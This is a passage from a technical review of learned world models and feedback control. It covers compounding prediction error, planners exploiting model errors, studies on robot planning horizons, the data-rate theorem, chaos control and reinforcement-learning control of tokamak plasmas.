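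Making the model more accurate lengthens the usable rollout only slowly, much as better measurement does for forecasts of a chaotic system. The bound reaches 100% after about 25 steps, and cutting the one-step error to a tenth delays that to about 48. The sensitivity $L$ matters more. If $L$ is 1, the errors add up to 50% after 50 steps. If $L$ is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10%, because old errors shrink as new ones arrive. Friction shrinks errors in a pushed block's speed as it brings the block to rest, whereas each bounce in the pinball game magnifies errors at least fivefold.

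The bound describes the worst case. Real errors partly cancel out, and few steps magnify them by the full factor $L$. But the bound assumes that $\varepsilon$ holds everywhere, and a learned model can be far less accurate in situations its training data didn't cover.

### Planners find the model's mistakes

Errors build up in any rollout, whatever actions it follows. A planner adds another problem because it uses the predictions to choose the actions. Suppose 800 candidate plans are equally good, and the model's predicted score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, which is the one with the largest overestimate. That overestimate averages about $3.2\sigma$ with 800 candidates and $1.4\sigma$ with eight.

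Real candidate plans resemble one another, so their errors aren't independent, but a longer search still has more chances to find a plan that scores well only because the model is wrong. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. GRASP had to guard against an extreme case, in which the model falsely predicted that the agent would reach its goal without acting. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* limits the size of each hand movement because larger movements are rare in the training data, which makes the model's predictions for them less reliable.

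One long-standing remedy is to keep rollouts short, so errors have less time to grow. Michael Janner and colleagues argued for this in 2019, using brief rollouts that started from real states. Another remedy is multi-step training, which Erik Talvitie (2014) and Arun Venkatraman and colleagues (2015) developed. A model trained only on single steps receives real states as input during training, but in a rollout it receives its own slightly wrong predictions. Multi-step training feeds those predictions back into the model, so it learns to correct for their errors.

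Researchers also use *ensembles*, which are several networks trained on the same task. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where training data are scarce, so a large difference is a sign that the predictions may be wrong. PETS, a planner that Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, averages each plan's score over rollouts from several networks, so one network's mistake is less likely to determine which plan is chosen. Averaging does not protect against a mistake that all the networks share.

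Today's robot models rely heavily on multi-step training. V-JEPA 2's predictor was trained on two-step rollouts as well as single steps. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model from Meta that gives single steps and its own longer rollouts equal weight in training. Short rollouts are also common at planning time, but a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can't predict whether it will reach a distant goal.

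### Good predictions, bad plans

Developers usually train a world model to minimise its average prediction error, then use it to choose actions. Nathan Lambert and colleagues (2020) named the difference between these two aims *objective mismatch*.

V-JEPA 2's grid, for example, has 256 cells. Suppose four show the gripper's fingers and the rim of a cup. One model has an error of 0.5 in those four cells and 0.01 in the rest, which averages 0.018. A second model has an error of 0.03 in every cell. Training would favour the first model, although the second is much better for grasping the cup. In Meta's trials, the arm usually grasped the cup by putting one finger inside it, and a slightly inaccurate movement missed the rim.

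Christopher Grimm and colleagues (2020) worked out what a model needs to get right. They call a model *value equivalent* to the real world if it gives the same answer whenever the agent calculates how good an action is. For a state, an action and a value function $v$, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{p}}\big[\hat{r} + \gamma\, v(s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

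where $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{r}$ are the model's predictions of the next state and the reward, $p$ and $r$ are the real ones, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The condition has to hold only for the policies and value functions that the agent will use. A model can therefore be wrong about the colour of the wall, or about anything else that doesn't affect reward. MuZero, which plays Go without predicting the board, is built on this principle.

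The drawback of a value-equivalent model is that it is tied to particular rewards, so a model that works for fetching cups may be useless for wiping tables. Each new goal adds another value function for which the value-equivalence equation must hold, so fewer models qualify. An open-ended agent, which can't list its future goals in advance, would need a model that is accurate about much more than any single task requires.

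Some developers are trying to train robot models more directly for making decisions. *D-JEPA* (2026) shows simulated grasps in which, from the same starting state, a plan from a "decision-aligned" model succeeds and a plan from the original model fails. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the alignment helps.

### A maze with two rooms

LeWorldModel, which Lucas Maes and colleagues released in 2026, learns to encode images and predict how they change. In TwoRoom, one of its test environments, a dot moves around two rooms joined by a door. In August 2026, Singh, an independent researcher, published an attempt to reproduce the results, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*. Singh rebuilt LeWorldModel from its published code and trained four versions for about six dollars each.

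The planner receives an image of the goal, taken from later in a recording of the dot's movements. Singh's most accurate model reached 94% of goals from 25 steps later but only 26% of those from 100 steps later. The table compares this model with an earlier version and with the weights that LeWorldModel's developers released. It gives the one-step prediction error as a share of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

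| Model | Prediction error | Goals reached at 25 steps | Goals reached at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.83 | 78% | 80% |
| Developers' released version | 0.41 | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.12 | 94% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 2% |

More accurate models planned better at 25 steps, but at 100 steps the least accurate model was by far the best planner. The two more accurate models tended to overshoot. With a limit of 50 moves, they finished farther from the goal on average than a dot moving at random.

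Singh offered no confirmed explanation at first, but later blamed the planner's scoring rule in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026). Singh first checked whether the corrected model's rollouts had become useless at long range and found that they had not. After 75 moves, their prediction error was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The planner looked only 25 moves ahead, well within this range.

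The planner scored each plan by the squared distance between the encoded final state and the encoded goal. For this to work, the distance between encodings should grow as the dot gets farther from the goal. The average distance between encodings grew only at short range, from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.0 for positions 60 to 80 units apart. It then levelled off and fell slightly for the most distant pairs, so a planner could improve its score by moving away from the goal.

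Singh then kept the corrected model and changed only the score. One new score decoded the dot's position from the encoding and measured its ordinary distance to the goal, which raised success at 100 steps from 26% to 88%. Another used a small network trained on recordings to estimate how many steps separate two images. With this score, the planner reached 98% of the goals.

The second score estimated straight-line distance less accurately than the first, but it led to better plans because it took the wall into account. For positions equally far apart, it was 24% higher on average when the wall lay between them. Distance between the original encodings was 4% lower in the same comparison.

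Errors in the model still mattered. On the developers' released weights, scoring by decoded position raised success from 14% to 70%, but scoring by the learned estimate of steps raised it only to 34%. The estimating network had trained mainly on encodings of real images, while a planner has to score predicted encodings. This model's predictions also drifted further from the real encodings. Singh added predicted states to the network's training, which made its estimates much better, but it still performed worse than decoded position.

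These results come from one toy task, with one training run per model and 50 attempts per result. The early version also used one past frame as context, while the other two used three, so prediction accuracy may not explain why its results differed. In another experiment, which Singh designed and registered in advance, a planner using the early version had a success rate 39 percentage points higher for goals in the same room than for goals across the wall. The difference disappeared with the corrected version, which shows that results from a single trained model can be misleading.

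### Measuring the plannable range

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, studied the same problem on robot tasks. They trained predictors on top of five existing image and video encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1. They tested the predictors mainly in Meta-World, where a simulated arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects.

They introduced a measure called the *plannable range*, the greatest distance to a target at which a world model still reliably ranks good actions above random ones. The test starts partway through a successful demonstration by an expert program. The world model rolls out the expert's next five control steps, each of which is two commands to the arm, and does the same for 100 random sequences. Each sequence $\mathbf{a}$ gets the score

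$$J(\mathbf{a}) = \min_{1 \leq k \leq K} \left[\,1 - \cos\big(\hat{z}_{t+k}(\mathbf{a}),\; z_{t+d}\big)\right]$$

where $\hat{z}_{t+k}(\mathbf{a})$ is the predicted state after $k$ steps, $K$ is the length of the rollout, and $z_{t+d}$ is the encoded image of the demonstration $d$ steps later. The cosine is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction, so lower scores are better. If the predictions are useful for planning, few random sequences should beat the expert's. The plannable range is the largest tested $d$ at which no more than 10% do on average.

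With five-step rollouts, the models could guide action five to ten control steps ahead, depending on the encoder. The expert typically needed about 33 control steps to finish a task, with a range of 16 to 53. For V-JEPA 2.1, 0.5% of random sequences scored better than the expert's when the target was five steps away, 5% at ten steps and 33% at twenty. On the drawer-closing task, 75% scored better at twenty steps, so choosing at random would have been better than trusting the score.

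These figures are approximate because they come from four tasks with doors and drawers, and the researchers tested no distances between ten and twenty steps. A looser threshold of 20% would raise the range for one encoder to twenty steps. Still, the measure seems to predict success. A simple rule based on it correctly forecast whether the planner would do well or badly on seven of eight further tasks.

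Alrasheed and colleagues also ran the test on 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm. The range was zero to five frames, or at most one second. The released V-JEPA 2 model favoured the recorded actions one frame ahead but was close to chance at ten frames. It had been trained on a different robot, and nobody used these predictions to control an arm, so the result is only a rough guide to its performance on familiar equipment.

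Using a predictor 81 times larger, with 306 million parameters instead of 3.8 million, improved the predictions but did not extend the range. For V-JEPA 2.1, training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended the range from five control steps to ten, but training on twenty-step rollouts did not extend it further.

Planning further ahead worked. When the target was twenty steps away and the rollouts were twenty steps long, no random action sequence beat the expert's, even with a predictor trained on only five steps. The predictions were still useful at that length despite compounding error. Shorter rollouts had failed because they ended too far from the target for the planner to tell good sequences from bad ones.

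### Is it the model or the score?

To separate prediction errors from scoring problems, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator, so every prediction was exact. The planner looked five control steps ahead and replanned after each step, using targets from an expert's run. The table shows how often it completed sixteen tasks.

| Distance to the target | Learned model | Exact simulator |
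|---|---|---|
| 5 control steps | 76% | 92% |
| 20 control steps | 40% | 41% |

Perfect prediction raised the success rate by 16 percentage points when the target was within the rollout, but by one point when the target was far beyond it. Even with perfect prediction, moving the target from five steps away to twenty lowered the success rate by 51 points.

The score favours plans that end close to the target, so it can penalise a necessary detour, such as reaching round the box for the cup. The block-stacking planner discarded good plans for the same reason. When the target is far away, many good and bad plans end at nearly the same distance from it, so they get similar scores.

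The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the world model, because the two planners also scored their plans differently. The planner with the simulator measured distance using the true positions of the hand and objects, while the planner with the learned model compared encoded images. This difference also affected another test, on eight tasks with targets twenty steps away. With five-step rollouts, the planner with the exact simulator succeeded in only 4% of attempts, compared with 17% for the planner with the learned model. Since the simulator's predictions were perfect, the lower success rate must have been due to the scoring method.

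Extending the rollouts to twenty steps, without increasing total computation, raised the learned model to 29% and the simulator to 46%. Prediction errors probably explain part of this new gap. A more accurate model therefore helps little while the target lies beyond the rollout, but it may help considerably once the rollout can reach it.

The researchers also tested how well the planner could complete whole tasks from a single image of the finished result, with up to 100 control steps per attempt.

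| How the planner worked | Success |
|---|---|
| Five-step rollouts, no new images after the first | 23% |
| Five-step rollouts, a new image after every step (MPC) | 30% |
| Thirty-step rollouts with MPC, for the same total computation | 47% |
| Five-step rollouts with MPC, plus expert subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

New images alone helped little, because they correct the planner's estimate of the current state without changing how it scores a distant goal. They helped more with thirty-step rollouts. When the planner could use six times as much computation, new images raised success from 36% to 52%.

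Nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's run of the same episode. The expert had in effect done the long-range planning, as people did when they chose the intermediate photographs for V-JEPA 2. The learned model still contributed. In a smaller comparison, a planner with the same kind of subgoals but an untrained predictor succeeded in less than 1% of attempts.

### Choosing among a policy's suggestions

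A vision-language-action model (VLA) can propose sensible actions, but it doesn't check what they will lead to. Alrasheed and colleagues combined one with a world model. At each control step, π0, a VLA they had fine-tuned on Meta-World, proposed eight action sequences. The world model rolled out each one for five steps, and the arm executed the first step of the sequence that came closest to a subgoal.

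Selecting from eight plausible proposals raised the success rate on the sixteen main tasks from 65% to 77%, and the rate did not fall on any task. In pick-and-place, successes rose from 4 to 12 out of 20. Selecting from so few proposals also gives a planner fewer chances to exploit the model's mistakes than searching through hundreds of random ones.

The VLA without the world model also lacked the expert's subgoals, so the comparison isn't quite even. But the subgoals alone can't explain the improvement, because an untrained world model with the same subgoals and proposals did worse than the VLA alone. On the seven tasks with the most room for improvement, the learned model achieved 82% of the gain from judging the proposals with the exact simulator.

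On four variations of familiar tasks, such as closing a tap instead of opening it, the world model raised the VLA's success rate from 25% to 49%. On four tasks with new objects or movements, such as hammering, it raised the rate only from 2.5% to about 6%; choosing the best proposal doesn't help much if every proposal is bad.

The world model could also plan by itself, using the cross-entropy method and the expert's subgoals. It solved 99% of the variations this way but only 10% of the new tasks. Breaking a task into short pieces evidently isn't enough when the task involves objects or movements that the model hasn't learned to predict, which is a serious limitation for open-ended behaviour.

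### Results on real robots

V-JEPA 2 remains one of the best-documented tests of a latent world model on real robot arms. The arms handled a cup and a box. They grasped the box in 25% of trials and moved it to a new place in 65%. Octo, the vision-language-action model that Meta used for comparison, succeeded in 0% and 10% of trials on the same two tasks. Both systems moved the empty hand to its target every time.

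These results depended on constant correction. In one reaching task, the hand needed to move about 10 centimetres, but the movement with the best predicted score was only about 5 centimetres. The arm could still reach its target because it replanned after every movement. The results also depended on the camera position, because the model has to infer from the image which direction each command will move the hand, and the base of the robot is often out of view. The researchers manually tried several camera positions before they found one that worked well.

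Video generators have done less well in the few tests that put them in control of a robot. In the laboratory where Meta compared them, Nvidia's Cosmos and V-JEPA 2 each succeeded in 20% of trials at grasping the box, but Cosmos completed no pick-and-place trials with either object. *World-in-World* (2026), which tests such models in closed loop across several tasks, concluded that following actions correctly matters more than producing attractive images. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* explains that a model producing realistic video may still lose track of hidden parts of the scene or show the wrong effect of an action.

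Latent models are improving quickly. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which predicts in terms of separate objects, reports 86% success at planning arm movements towards a goal image in the REALM test environment, compared with 35% for V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its success to 58%, so the predictor's design can matter a great deal.

RoboJEPA provides the strongest evidence that scale helps. Zholus and colleagues trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on data from 12 types of robot, including 6,692 hours with recorded actions. They found that the error of a model's rollouts falls predictably with the computation $C$ used in training:

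$$\text{error} = A\,C^{\,\alpha - \gamma \ln C} + E$$

The constants $A$, $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $E$ come from fitting the formula to the results. $E$ is the error that more computation can't remove. RoboJEPA predicts a single future for each action, so some of $E$ may come from outcomes that the images don't determine, such as how far a box slides on a surface of unknown friction.

Models with lower rollout error also planned better. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters and more than $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training could solve tasks that required both handling objects and making a move that looked wrong at first. On a real arm, larger models were also more successful at grasping, lifting and pick-and-place. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. RoboJEPA needed only a single photograph of the final state, whereas V-JEPA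 2 also needed intermediate photographs for pick-and-place.

These findings seem to conflict with those of the other two studies, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Alrasheed and colleagues found no benefit from a larger predictor when the rollout stopped short of the target, whereas Zholus and colleagues used longer planning horizons for harder tasks. Their largest model also had 26 times as many parameters as the largest in the plannable-range study.

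In Singh's maze, each version of the model learned its own encoding, so the score changed along with the predictions. The RoboJEPA models all share one fixed encoder, so their scores are comparable across sizes. Zholus and colleagues report that the models improved steadily with scale when they used V-JEPA 2.1's encoder, but not when they used V-JEPA 2's.

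## When can feedback replace long-range prediction?

V-JEPA 2's robot arm could reach its targets despite inaccurate predictions because it observed the scene again after every movement. The same approach works on many systems that nobody can forecast. If a controller corrects an exponentially growing error often enough, the error stays small and the controller has to predict only as far as the next correction.

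### How much a controller needs to know

Suppose the player in Heninger's pinball game could nudge the ball once per bounce. Let $x$ be the ball's distance from the path the player wants, $a$ the factor by which this distance grows between bounces, and $u$ the effect of the nudge:

$$x_{n+1} = a\,x_n + u_n$$

A player who could measure $x$ exactly would remove the error by setting $u = -ax$, but a much cruder measurement is enough to keep the error under control. Suppose the player knows only that the ball is somewhere in a strip of width $w$. With $a = 5$ and without a measurement, the strip will be $5w$ wide by the next bounce. A sensor that can send $M$ different messages can tell the player which of $M$ equal slices of the strip contains the ball. The player then nudges the ball as if it were in the middle of that slice, and the strip is $5w/M$ wide after the bounce. With four messages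 the strip widens by a quarter at each bounce, and with six it narrows by a sixth.

A choice among $M$ messages carries $\log_2 M$ bits of information. The controller therefore needs more than $\log_2 |a|$ bits per step to stabilise the system when $|a|$ is above 1. This is the *data-rate theorem*, and it holds however the messages are used. For fivefold growth, the threshold is about 2.3 bits per bounce.

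Forecasting twelve bounces without touching the ball takes about 28 extra bits of precision in the starting position, because the error grows by a factor of $5^{12}$. A controller with feedback uses the same 28 bits over twelve bounces, but receives them a few at a time. It never has to distinguish anything smaller than a sixth of the strip, and it can continue for as long as messages arrive.

Real systems also suffer random disturbances. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) adds a random term to the equation and proves how many possible messages a controller needs at each step to keep the average size of the error bounded. The answer is the whole-number part of $a$, plus one. The pinball needs six possible messages, and any system whose errors grow but less than double at each step needs two, which is a single bit.

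If no disturbance exceeds some size $B$, a simple controller keeps a running bound $C$ on the error and updates it at every step:

$$C_{n+1} = \frac{a}{M}\,C_n + B$$

The bound settles at $B/(1 - a/M)$. If disturbances move the pinball by up to 0.1 millimetres per bounce, six messages keep it within 0.6 millimetres of its path. A hundred messages would reduce that distance only to 0.105 millimetres, so very precise sensing adds little. When disturbances have no maximum size, a rare large one can throw the ball outside the bound. Kostina and colleagues' controller therefore uses an occasional message to check whether the bound still holds. If it doesn't, the controller stops pushing and searches exponentially larger ranges until it finds the state again.

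The theorem assumes a linear system with a known growth factor, messages that arrive without errors, and nudges of any size. Kostina and colleagues extend their result to fixed delays and to channels that lose a small share of messages, and *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) deals with a growth factor that varies unpredictably. In a system with several unstable directions, each one adds to the number of bits needed, according to the second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*.

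Nonlinear systems also have a threshold, called topological feedback entropy. *Ergodicity of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2021) describes it as the data rate a controller must exceed to keep the system within a bounded region. But *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that holding a nonlinear system at a point, keeping it in a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. In pinball, the linear equation holds only while the error is much smaller than a disk. Once the ball has missed the disk, a controller that relies on the equation can't bring it back.

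### Using chaos to steer

Chaos can even reduce the effort needed for control. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* how tiny adjustments can turn chaotic motion into regular motion. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many *unstable periodic orbits*, which are cycles that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. The system comes close to one cycle, leaves it, and later passes close to another.

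Their method starts with a recording of the system, from which the experimenter finds some of these cycles and picks the most useful one. No equations of motion are necessary. The experimenter then measures how fast the system leaves the chosen cycle and how the cycle shifts when some adjustable setting, such as a voltage, changes slightly. After that, the controller waits until the system happens to come close to the cycle. In the simplest case, the distance $e$ from the cycle then follows almost the same equation as the nudged pinball:

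$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + c\,p_n$$

Here $p$ is the change in the setting and $c$ its effect. The controller chooses $p = -ae/c$, which cancels the error. If $p$ can't exceed $p_{\max}$, the controller can act only when $e$ is smaller than $|c|\,p_{\max}/|a|$, so weaker adjustments mean a longer wait. Ott and colleagues used the Hénon map, a pair of equations, as their test case. Their formula implies that making the adjustments ten times weaker lengthens the average wait for this map about 15-fold. Random noise can also push the system away from the cycle, and the controller then has to wait again.

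In a system that isn't chaotic, small adjustments produce only small changes. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000) explain in *The control of chaos* that producing a new behaviour in such a system generally takes pushes about as large as the motion itself. They list successful experiments in controlling chaos in a magnetoelastic ribbon, lasers, a chemical reaction and a rabbit heart. They also say that controlling patterns spread out in space, as in turbulent fluids, was still an open problem, so these experiments don't show that anyone could control the weather this way.

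In *targeting*, a controller steers the system toward the chosen state instead of waiting for it to approach. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) showed that small perturbations can direct a chaotic system quickly to a target, even with some noise. If deviations grow fivefold at each bounce, a nudge of one micrometre shifts the pinball by 2 centimetres after about six bounces. But measurement errors grow just as fast, so a player who doesn't know the ball's position to within a micrometre can't tell where the nudge will send it. Stopping a tornado with the flap of a wing would likewise require knowing the rest of the atmosphere more precisely than the disturbance from that flap. Targeting therefore still depends on prediction, although corrections along the way can reduce how far ahead each prediction has to reach.

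Spaceflight is well suited to feedback because the equations are well known, disturbances are small, and there is plenty of time to measure and correct. The combined gravity of the Earth and the Moon makes some trajectories chaotic. According to *The Earth-Moon CR3BP*, mission designers used to avoid these trajectories because keeping a probe on course took frequent and wasteful corrections. The paper's numerical survey found 287 fast, low-energy orbits that pass repeatedly near both bodies and could be stabilised with small impulses. The control algorithm pushes the craft onto a path that leads naturally back to its orbit, which is much easier than pushing it straight back.

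In 1991, Japan's Hiten probe took a sensitive, low-energy route to the Moon because it lacked the fuel for a conventional approach. The journey took about five months instead of a few days.

### Stability without sensors

Sometimes an engineer can remove the instability, so that the system needs neither prediction nor feedback. A pendulum balanced above its pivot normally falls over. For a light rod 20 centimetres long with a weight at the top, a small tilt grows by a factor of $e$ about every 0.14 seconds. In 1951 the physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained why shaking the pivot rapidly up and down can keep such a pendulum upright. For small shakes of amplitude $A$ and angular frequency $\omega$, and a rod of length $L$, the condition is

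$$A^2 \omega^2 > 2gL$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With an amplitude of one centimetre, the 20-centimetre pendulum needs about 32 shakes per second.

Shaking the pivot changes the system's growth factor so that small tilts no longer grow on average, even though the motor receives no information about the tilt. This is consistent with the data-rate theorem, which concerns a correction added to a system whose growth factor stays above 1.

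The Blind Juggler, a robot built by Philipp Reist and Raffaello D'Andrea at ETH Zurich, bounces a ball on a paddle without a camera. The paddle is slightly concave, so a ball that has drifted sideways bounces back towards the middle. The paddle also slows down as it meets the ball, which evens out the height of the bounces. Pinball disks are convex, so they spread nearby paths apart. Skilled pinball players avoid much of this problem by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp, where its path is easier to predict.

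### Fast hands and hopping machines

A fast enough robot can react to events that would be hard to predict. Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors. Within about a millisecond, a high-speed camera recognises the shape the human hand is forming. The robot then forms the winning shape too quickly for the person to notice the delay, so it doesn't need to predict the person's choice.

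Marc Raibert's one-legged hopping machines of the early 1980s balanced by correcting their motion at every hop. While the machine was in the air, its computer estimated how far the body would travel during the next contact with the ground and placed the foot half that distance ahead, with a slight adjustment to speed up or slow down. The calculation covered only the next landing, but the machine could correct its balance again at each later one.

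### Holding a plasma in place

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. Stretching the plasma vertically improves confinement but makes its position unstable, so any vertical displacement grows exponentially unless the control system corrects it. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds. Most tokamaks use *PID control*, which calculates each correction from the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing, without simulating the future.

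In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to control the shape and position of the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. They trained a policy in a simulator, then used it on the real machine to set the voltages of the magnetic coils directly from raw sensor readings.

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, did the same on a larger machine in San Diego. Their policy, a small neural network, issues a command every 0.25 milliseconds. The conventional method first calculates the plasma's shape, which takes one to two milliseconds. In 11 test discharges, the better-trained policies usually kept the plasma's centre within 0.7 centimetres of its target.

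*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned policy with PID control on a Chinese tokamak. The basic version of the policy observes only the plasma's height and sets the voltage of one control coil. The learned policy controlled the plasma in more than ten discharges. In seven of them, the researchers compared 100 milliseconds of PID control with the next 100 milliseconds under the policy. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 millimetres, and the policy used less voltage in all seven.

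The learned policy was therefore more efficient but not clearly more accurate than a method that makes no forecasts. The comparison covers only short periods, and controlling a whole discharge reliably is much harder. In an earlier series of 251 discharges on the same machine, 38% ended in a disruption (a sudden loss of the plasma), and vertical displacement accounted for 77% of the identified causes.

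### Can speed, prediction and strength replace one another?

These examples suggest that a fast controller can manage with crude predictions and weak pushes, while a slow one needs better predictions or stronger pushes. A simple calculation shows how far this is true. Suppose an error of size $\varepsilon$ appears and grows at rate $\lambda$, and the controller responds after a delay $\tau$. Its strongest push can reduce the error at a rate $U$. By the time it acts, the error has reached $\varepsilon e^{\lambda\tau}$ and is growing at $\lambda$ times that size. The push can reverse this growth only if

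$$\tau < \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{U}{\lambda\,\varepsilon}$$

This has the same form as the prediction horizon of a chaotic system, except that the tolerated error is $U/\lambda$, the largest error that the push can undo. Feedback removes the need to predict further ahead than the delay, but the delay must be shorter than this horizon.

The three quantities trade off at very unequal rates. Doubling the strength of the push or halving the initial error allows the delay to lengthen by only $\ln 2/\lambda$, the time in which the error doubles. The nudged pinball shows how quickly delay makes correction harder. In the table, a disturbance moves the ball by up to 0.1 millimetres per bounce, and the player has exact measurements and a perfect model of the bounces. The size of a nudge is how far it moves the ball at the next bounce.

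| Delay in the measurement (bounces) | Largest remaining error | Largest nudge needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 1 | 0.6 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 2 | 3.1 mm | 12.5 mm |
| 3 | 15.6 mm | 62.5 mm |

With a delay of three bounces, the player would need a nudge larger than the 5-centimetre gap between the disks. The error would also be close to the radius of a disk, where the linear equation stops being reliable. Better prediction can't help, because the player's model is already perfect and the remaining errors come from disturbances too recent for the player to have measured.

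Prediction can make up for a slow controller when disturbances are small. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) adapted the method of Ott and colleagues to systems that move faster than the controller can measure and respond. Their controller calculates each adjustment one or more cycles before it is due. They demonstrated this numerically on the Hénon map.

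A controller limited to small actions can also succeed by taking more time, as Hiten did. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) describes slow convergence as a drawback of controlling a nonlinear system with small actions. Waiting works only if the system returns to a favourable state by itself and does no damage in the meantime, so it wouldn't help a falling robot, which doesn't return upright by itself.

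Feedback works only if its corrections are strong enough to overcome the disturbance, however fast they are. Speed matters most when errors grow fast, which is why a pencil is harder to balance on a fingertip than a broomstick. A person takes roughly 0.2 seconds to react, and in that time a small tilt about doubles for a one-metre stick but grows sevenfold for a 15-centimetre pencil.

### Where feedback fails

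A controller can't correct an error that its sensors don't detect. Subbotin and colleagues treat plasma control as a partially observable problem because the temperature and pressure inside the plasma are rarely available in real time. When the plasma was heated more than in the discharge used for training, one of their early policies held the centre in place but let the outer edge move much closer to the wall. To train later policies, they used temperature and density profiles measured in real discharges, scaling them differently for each episode and keeping them constant within it. With these policies, changes in heating had no visible effect on the position of the plasma's centre.

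Feedback can also fail when the system starts to respond differently to control. On EXL-50U, the learned policy worked well while the plasma current was steady. When the current began to fall, the plasma drifted from its target and oscillated more strongly under the same policy. Xing, Ma and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the plasma and the model used in training, and suggest that future controllers may have to update the model during the discharge.

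Delays and weak actuators both mattered in a simulation of the Chinese tokamak EAST. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to increase the plasma's current and density and change its shape over 1.2 seconds. The policy acts every millisecond. Changes to the coil currents take effect within milliseconds, but gas from the fuel valve takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to change the density. Training gave little weight to rewards more than about 100 milliseconds away, so the policy had difficulty learning from the effects of its fuelling decisions.

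The policy also had to move the plasma off the inner wall and into a *diverted* shape, in which magnetic fields define its edge. This happens only after a few hundred actions, and a policy that never attempts it still gets a good reward for holding the plasma steady. Reaching around a box for a cup is difficult for the same reason, because correcting the present error doesn't lead to the necessary detour. The researchers added a large reward for the diverted shape to address this.

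In 1,024 test scenarios, the policy achieved the diverted shape in 86% and held it to the end in 58%. In the third of scenarios with the highest target currents, it held the shape to the end only 28% of the time. Failures were most common when the target required a high current in a narrow plasma. Adishchev and colleagues believe that such a high current density may be impossible without external heating. If so, a better policy wouldn't help, because the available actuators can't produce the required state.

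Feedback can't undo an irreversible action. If a robot pushes a wall too high up and it falls over, the next camera image shows the mistake too late. Even a controller that works well on average may eventually allow an error that it can't undo. The first part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* considers feedback over a noisy channel on which no code can rule out mistaken messages. For any controller, the probability of a large error then falls no faster than a power of its size. If that power were two, errors ten times as large would be a hundred times rarer, whereas under a bell curve they would be almost impossible. The system in the mathematical model recovers from these rare large errors, but a real plasma may hit the wall of the tokamak before it can recover.

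Feedback is also of little use when a decision is made once and its results arrive late. A town that builds a sea wall may wait decades for a storm that tests it. If a test comes every 30 years, the town can make only about three corrections in a century, so it has to rely on a forecast of how often floods reach a given height. It can reduce that dependence by building foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall, so that it can raise the wall later if measurements show that the sea level has risen enough to require it.

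## Does capable behaviour need forward planning at all?

PID controllers hold a tokamak's plasma in place without simulating the future. Their job is narrow, but some researchers have argued that far more varied behaviour can also arise without planning. Others have proved that an agent able to reach enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. Both claims can be true, because an agent can know how its environment works without using that knowledge to plan.

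### Ants and drink cans

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon described an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant has only a general sense of where home is and can't foresee obstacles, so it turns when it meets one. The complexity of the path comes from the beach, and Simon suggested that much of the apparent complexity of human behaviour also comes from the environment.

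An ant that always heads for home and turns when blocked could get stuck in a dead end. In 1987 Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov showed that an agent needs to remember very little to get out of one. Their imaginary robot walks straight towards its target until it hits an obstacle. It then circles the obstacle, remembers the point on the edge closest to the target, returns to that point and heads for the target again. On a flat surface, this method finds any target that the robot can reach. The path is never longer than the straight-line distance plus one and a half times the perimeters of the obstacles it meets. The robot has no map and predicts nothing, but it must always know where it is, and collisions must be harmless.

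Rodney Brooks of MIT built real robots along similar lines and defended the approach in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view as the claim that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without an internal copy. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. Its arm began to reach when its wheels stopped in front of a can, and its hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. The arm never sent the hand a signal to close, and Herbert had no plan to revise if someone took the can away. However, Herbert could only collect cans, and people had designed each behaviour for that job.

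### What robots without search can do

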